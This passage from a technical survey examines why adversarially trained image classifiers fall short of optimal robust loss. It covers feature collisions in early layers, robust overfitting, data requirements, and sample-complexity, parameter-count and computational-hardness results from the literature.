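For photographs, we can estimate only R(f₄), so we cannot compute the brackets directly. Researchers instead vary one cause at a time, or study a setting where one cause is absent. For example, a shortage of data cannot explain a high loss on the training images.

### What the early layers have already lost

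A network processes an image layer by layer. If an adversary can alter a 3 and a 7 so that both produce the same features at some layer, the later layers cannot distinguish them. *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) derives a bound from this by fixing the early layers of a trained network and computing the lowest loss that any classifier could reach using only the features from those layers.

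Let φ be the function that turns an image into features. Two images u and v of different classes now conflict if the adversary can give them the same features. The smallest budget that allows this is

ε_φ(u, v) = min over ũ, ṽ with φ(ũ) = φ(ṽ) of max(‖u − ũ‖, ‖v − ṽ‖).

Without φ, the altered images themselves would have to match, and the smallest budget at which u and v conflict would be half the distance between them. Fixing φ can lower this budget but never raise it, because identical images always have identical features. Once the conflicts are known, the OptProb algorithm computes the optimal cross-entropy as before.

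Let L₀ be the optimum over all classifiers, and L_k the optimum when the first k layers are fixed. Any classifier that uses the features of layer k also depends on those of layer k − 1, so L_k never falls as k grows. If the whole network has a loss of L on the same images, and K layers are fixed in all, then

L − L₀ = (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₁) + … + (L_K − L_{K−1}) + (L − L_K).

A better classifier on the same features could remove the last bracketed term. Each of the other terms is a loss from one layer that later layers cannot recover.

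For a linear layer and an ℓ2 adversary, ε_φ is half the length of the part of v − u that the layer preserves. Suppose two images differ by 6 in one direction and by 8 in a perpendicular direction, so they are 10 apart and conflict at a budget of 5. If the layer discards the second direction, they conflict at a budget of 3. Magnifying the features does not change ε_φ, because the budget limits changes to the image.

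ReLU units also lose information, because they turn every negative number into zero. Bhagoji and colleagues give the example of a pair of ReLUs applied to u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). The points are about 12.04 apart, so without the ReLUs the adversary would need a budget of 6.02 to make them coincide. With the ReLUs, a budget of 5 is enough, because the adversary can move u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5), which both give the features (4, 0).

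With several layers, the search for the closest collision is no longer convex. But if we fix which ReLUs are on, the network is linear and a convex program finds the closest collision for that pattern. The algorithm starts with the pattern at the midpoint of u and v, where a collision exists. It then switches units that prevent a smaller budget, solves again, and stops when nothing improves. The result may be a local minimum, so the algorithm can overestimate ε_φ and miss conflicts. But every collision it finds is real, so the lower bound on the loss is valid. A modified version of PGD was far worse at finding collisions.

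The algorithm measures every move in the original image, however deep the layer. Measuring distances between feature vectors would be simpler, but it gives wrong answers. Suppose the only feature is a point's angle as seen from the origin. A small move can change the angle completely if the point is near the origin, but hardly changes it if the point is far away.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested two-class problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at ℓ2 budgets from 2 to 6. Their main network was fully connected, with layers of 300, 200 and 2 units. The first linear layer raised the lower bound on the loss, and the first set of ReLUs raised it much further. The second linear layer added little, but the second set of ReLUs had a measurable effect, particularly in the network trained without an adversary.

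These images have 784 pixels, so a layer of 300 units discards at least 484 directions whatever its weights. If the difference between two images were spread evenly over all directions, the layer would preserve about 62% of the difference's length, and the budget needed for a conflict would shrink by the same factor. Consistent with this reasoning, networks with layers half or a quarter as wide had less robust features. The first linear layer of a convolutional network, which outputs more values than the image contains, did not raise the bound.

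Adversarial training made the features more robust than ordinary training did, but each increase in the training budget helped less, and some layers were less robust when trained at a larger budget than at a smaller one. TRADES and ordinary adversarial training gave clearly different results in the first linear layer, but the difference had largely disappeared by the second set of ReLUs.

The method treats a layer as perfectly robust if different inputs always give different outputs, because a later layer could in principle undo any harm. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, point out that the intermediate layers of convolutional networks are usually much larger than the image, so the method is uninformative for them. They add a random linear projection to fewer dimensions after the layer and compute the bound there. This gives a useful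 comparison between layers, but the resulting bound on loss applies only to classifiers that take the projected features as input, not to the original network.

An experiment in the 2021 cross-entropy paper by Bhagoji and colleagues suggests that lost information is not always what limits a network. Leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of erasing them, so it causes no collisions of its own. On MNIST at ε = 3.0, the training loss was 0.103 with leaky ReLU and 0.106 with ordinary ReLU. The test loss was higher with leaky ReLU, at 0.348 compared with 0.236.

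Attack experiments differ on where in the network robustness fails. *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* finds that all layers of an adversarially trained network contribute to its robustness, but the earlier ones contribute more. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports that when an attack makes a ResNet-152 misclassify a CIFAR-10 image, the features at early and intermediate layers still mostly match the true class. These findings are compatible with the collision results, because a standard attack changes one image just enough to alter the final answer, while a collision requires changing two images and usually a much larger budget.

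### Larger and different networks

Larger networks should come closer to the optimal loss if the architecture were the main obstacle. Dai and colleagues trained three sizes of WideResNet on planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10 and compared their training losses. The larger networks had lower losses at an ℓ2 budget of 1, where the optimal loss is zero. At larger budgets this advantage generally disappeared, and the losses approached those of random guessing.

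At ε = 3 on CIFAR-10, removing the images that even the optimal classifier cannot fully protect raised the loss over the whole training set from 0.57 to 0.64. The optimal loss is still close to zero at this budget, so there can have been few such images, and they probably did not prevent the network from learning the rest.

Some vulnerability is present before training, since even convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that an input x with d features typically has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d. This is essentially the smallest distance possible, and a single gradient step finds such an example. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so a change of about 2% of the image's ℓ2 norm is enough, up to a constant factor.

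In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) tested architectures whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. These networks could fit the training images robustly and could generalise well when robustness was not required, and struggled only to generalise robustly. The budget was small, an ℓ2 change of 36/255, so this result doesn't contradict the failures to fit at much larger budgets. Prach and Lampert also cite a large comparison in which very different architectures and training methods reached similar robust accuracy, which would be surprising if architecture were the main limit.

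### Overfitting and extra data

Ordinary networks often keep improving on new images long after they fit the training set, but adversarially trained networks usually don't. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that after a certain point, further training lowered the robust loss on training images but raised it on test images. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, using the network from an earlier point in training reduced the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, the original PGD training performed as well as the best methods of the time.

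Better optimisation of the training loss moves f₄ towards f₃ in the sum above, but it can also widen the total gap. When it does, the limited-data bracket must be substantial, because f₃ itself does poorly on new images.

In *On Intriguing Layer-Wise Properties of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Nguyen et al. (2024) eliminated robust overfitting by restricting only the later layers and training the earlier ones as usual. Part of the poor generalisation can therefore be avoided without changing the training images.

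More data also helps. Prach and Lampert found that robust performance rose reliably with training set size on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they call the amount of data the main factor. To explain this, they show that networks can classify CIFAR-10 accurately using only the directions in which images hardly vary. A robust classifier cannot use such features, because a small change can erase them, so it has to learn from whatever remains.

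The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much each limitation reduces accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. By this estimate, their best network loses about four points to its limited size and about six to the limited number of training images. Perfect synthetic images would eventually add another six. The remaining ten points or so separate the predicted plateau from perfect accuracy, and may still be partly due to the architecture and the loss function.

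### The case against training methods

The lower bounds do not rule out a better classifier. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) explored what one could look like by measuring the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes). The table compares the smallest distances with twice the usual budget, which is the separation a perfectly robust classifier needs.

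| Dataset | Twice the usual budget | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images, which were duplicates with different labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also had a handful of such images.

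If every two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. One such classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. An unaltered example has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class. A change smaller than r alters each score by less than 1, so the true class still has the lowest score. The scores also change gradually near the data, a property called local Lipschitzness or local smoothness.

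Yang and colleagues then examined existing training methods and found that the most robust networks were also the smoothest, but did much worse on test images than on training images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and for a method that also uses unlabelled images. They conclude that robust training loses accuracy because of current methods, not because of an inherent tradeoff.

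The existence proof assumes that we know every possible member of each class. If we have only the training images, the same rule becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which gets fewer than half of CIFAR-10 test images right. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the distances they measured between test and training images do not imply perfect robustness on the population. The random noise images with coin-toss labels from the section on populations would pass the same test, with a smallest distance of about 0.9 for datasets the size of CIFAR-10.

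### Robust classifiers that need too much data

Prach and Lampert constructed a problem in which a robust classifier exists but cannot be learned from a reasonable amount of data. Each input has d features. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of them. The last feature is a tiny number whose sign gives the label.

A classifier that uses only the last feature has perfect ordinary accuracy, but an adversary can set that feature to zero. A robust classifier therefore has to use the rule for the other features, which would make it robust to any change smaller than 1. But the rule's output for one combination of features gives no information about its output for the others, so a learner can only guess on combinations it has not seen. With 23 features, the first 22 have about 4.2 million combinations. A training set of 50,000 examples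 covers at most 1.2% of them, so the learner's average robust error is at least 49%.

They also proved a matching guarantee. Suppose that each of the d features lies between 0 and 1, and that some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to δ. Then 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples are enough for nearest-neighbour classification to reach an average robust accuracy of 99% at a budget of δ/2. The proof divides the space into cells of width δ and shows that a new input rarely falls into a cell without a training example. If the separation of 0.212 in CIFAR-10 held for the whole population, δ would be 0.106 and the formula would give about 10³⁰⁷³ images. That many would suffice for any distribution with that separation, but photographs may need far fewer.

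Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that a learner that must choose a classifier from a fixed set can fail against an adversary, however it chooses, even when the set's VC dimension is 1. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. Without an adversary, a finite VC dimension guarantees that choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors works, given enough data.

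The construction uses 3m inputs whose neighbourhoods do not overlap, all with the same label. Each classifier labels all the inputs correctly, but for m of them, it mislabels a nearby point. The data contain only the 2m inputs around which one particular classifier makes no mistakes. After m examples, a learner can choose a classifier that makes no mistakes around the inputs it has seen, but it has no information about which of the others occur in the data. The classifier it chooses has an average robust risk of at least 1/4. The full set of classifiers contains a construction like this for every m, so no fixed amount of data is enough.

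A learner that may choose a classifier outside the set, called an improper learner, can give every input the same label and make no errors. More generally, Montasser and his coauthors proved that some improper learner succeeds for every set with a finite VC dimension. According to Montasser's thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), the number of examples such a learner needs is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension. Ordinary adversarial training is proper because it returns one network of the chosen architecture. The theorem shows that this restriction can matter, though nobody has shown that it does for image networks.

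### Robust classifiers that need more parameters

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting data smoothly can require a very large network. Their theorem applies to n examples with d features and noisy labels, where the inputs have length about 1 and come from a distribution with strong concentration of measure. If a network with p parameters of moderate size fits the labels more closely than the noise justifies, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(nd/p). About n parameters can be enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit needs about nd.

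For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. The leading RobustBench network has 366 million parameters, so it passes this rough test for the original images. But it was trained on up to 500 million synthetic images, and fitting all their labels smoothly could require over a trillion parameters.

Several things weaken the comparison. Photographs seem much less concentrated than the theorem assumes, and their effective dimension is probably well below 3,072, which would reduce the required number of parameters. The Lipschitz constant also measures the function's steepest slope anywhere, while a robust classifier only has to be smooth near the data.

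### Robust classifiers that are hard to compute

Trained networks may also fall short because there is no fast way to find a robust classifier, even when one exists and the data suffice to identify it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proposed this explanation in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018). They first showed that, for a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing time can find one from relatively few examples. The usual argument is that the learner can test every candidate on the data, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. This conclusion does not apply to Prach and Lampert's problem, which has 2^(2^(d−1)) possible rules, because the logarithm of that number is itself exponential in d.

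Bubeck and his coauthors constructed a task that a simple linear classifier solves when there is no adversary. A robust classifier also exists, but no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model can learn one. In this model, the learner receives approximate averages over the data but cannot look at individual examples. Many standard learning methods work this way. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions, but algorithms outside the model may do better. Gaussian elimination, for example, quickly learns some rules that no statistical query algorithm can learn efficiently.

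Later results cover all efficient algorithms, but they depend on assumptions from cryptography. Their constructions hide the robust information behind a secret, much as encryption hides a message. A classifier that contains the secret is robust, but the learner cannot recover the secret from the examples in reasonable time.

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018 | Nothing, but it covers only statistical query algorithms |
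| The same three with Yin Tat Lee, 2018 | Factoring large numbers is hard |
| Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019 | One-way functions exist; a second construction assumes that learning parity with noise is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Learning parity with noise means recovering a hidden rule about odd and even sums when some of the answers are wrong. None of these assumptions has a proof. One-way functions can exist only if P differs from NP, which was still an open question in December 2026. The assumption that factoring is hard is the most vulnerable, because a large quantum computer could factor efficiently. Degwekar and his coauthors also proved a converse, that any task of this type would yield one-way functions, so this kind of barrier can't exist without them.

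The theorems prove that such tasks exist, but they don't show that recognising cats is one of them. Prach and Lampert, like Bubeck and his coauthors, point to human vision as evidence that accurate and robust classification is possible. But people may have far more experience to learn from than a network trained on CIFAR-10, so human vision is better evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists than that one can be learned from a fixed dataset.

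### Poor training or an unreachable yardstick

At budgets where the optimum on the training images is zero, neither missing data nor computational hardness can explain the gap there, because nearest-neighbour classification reaches that optimum without training. Every altered image lies within ε of its original, and every image of another class is farther away. So when the WideResNets of Dai and colleagues fail to fit three classes at such a budget, the cause must be the networks or the way they are trained.

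But reaching zero in this way has little practical value, since the same classifier does badly on new photographs. We want a network that fits the training images robustly and also generalises, and we cannot tell from the bound over all classifiers whether such a network is achievable. At small perturbation budgets, networks can already fit the training images under attack, but they do much worse on new ones. Early stopping and dropout recover some of the lost accuracy without new data, so training methods also account for part of this gap. We do not know how much of the rest a better method could recover from the same 50,000 images.

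A fairer benchmark would be the lowest robust risk that any learner can reach from n examples in a realistic amount of time. The Gaussian model comes closest to providing this, because a formula gives the best average risk for each n and a simple rule achieves it. For photographs, the nearest substitute is a scaling law, which covers only one training method.
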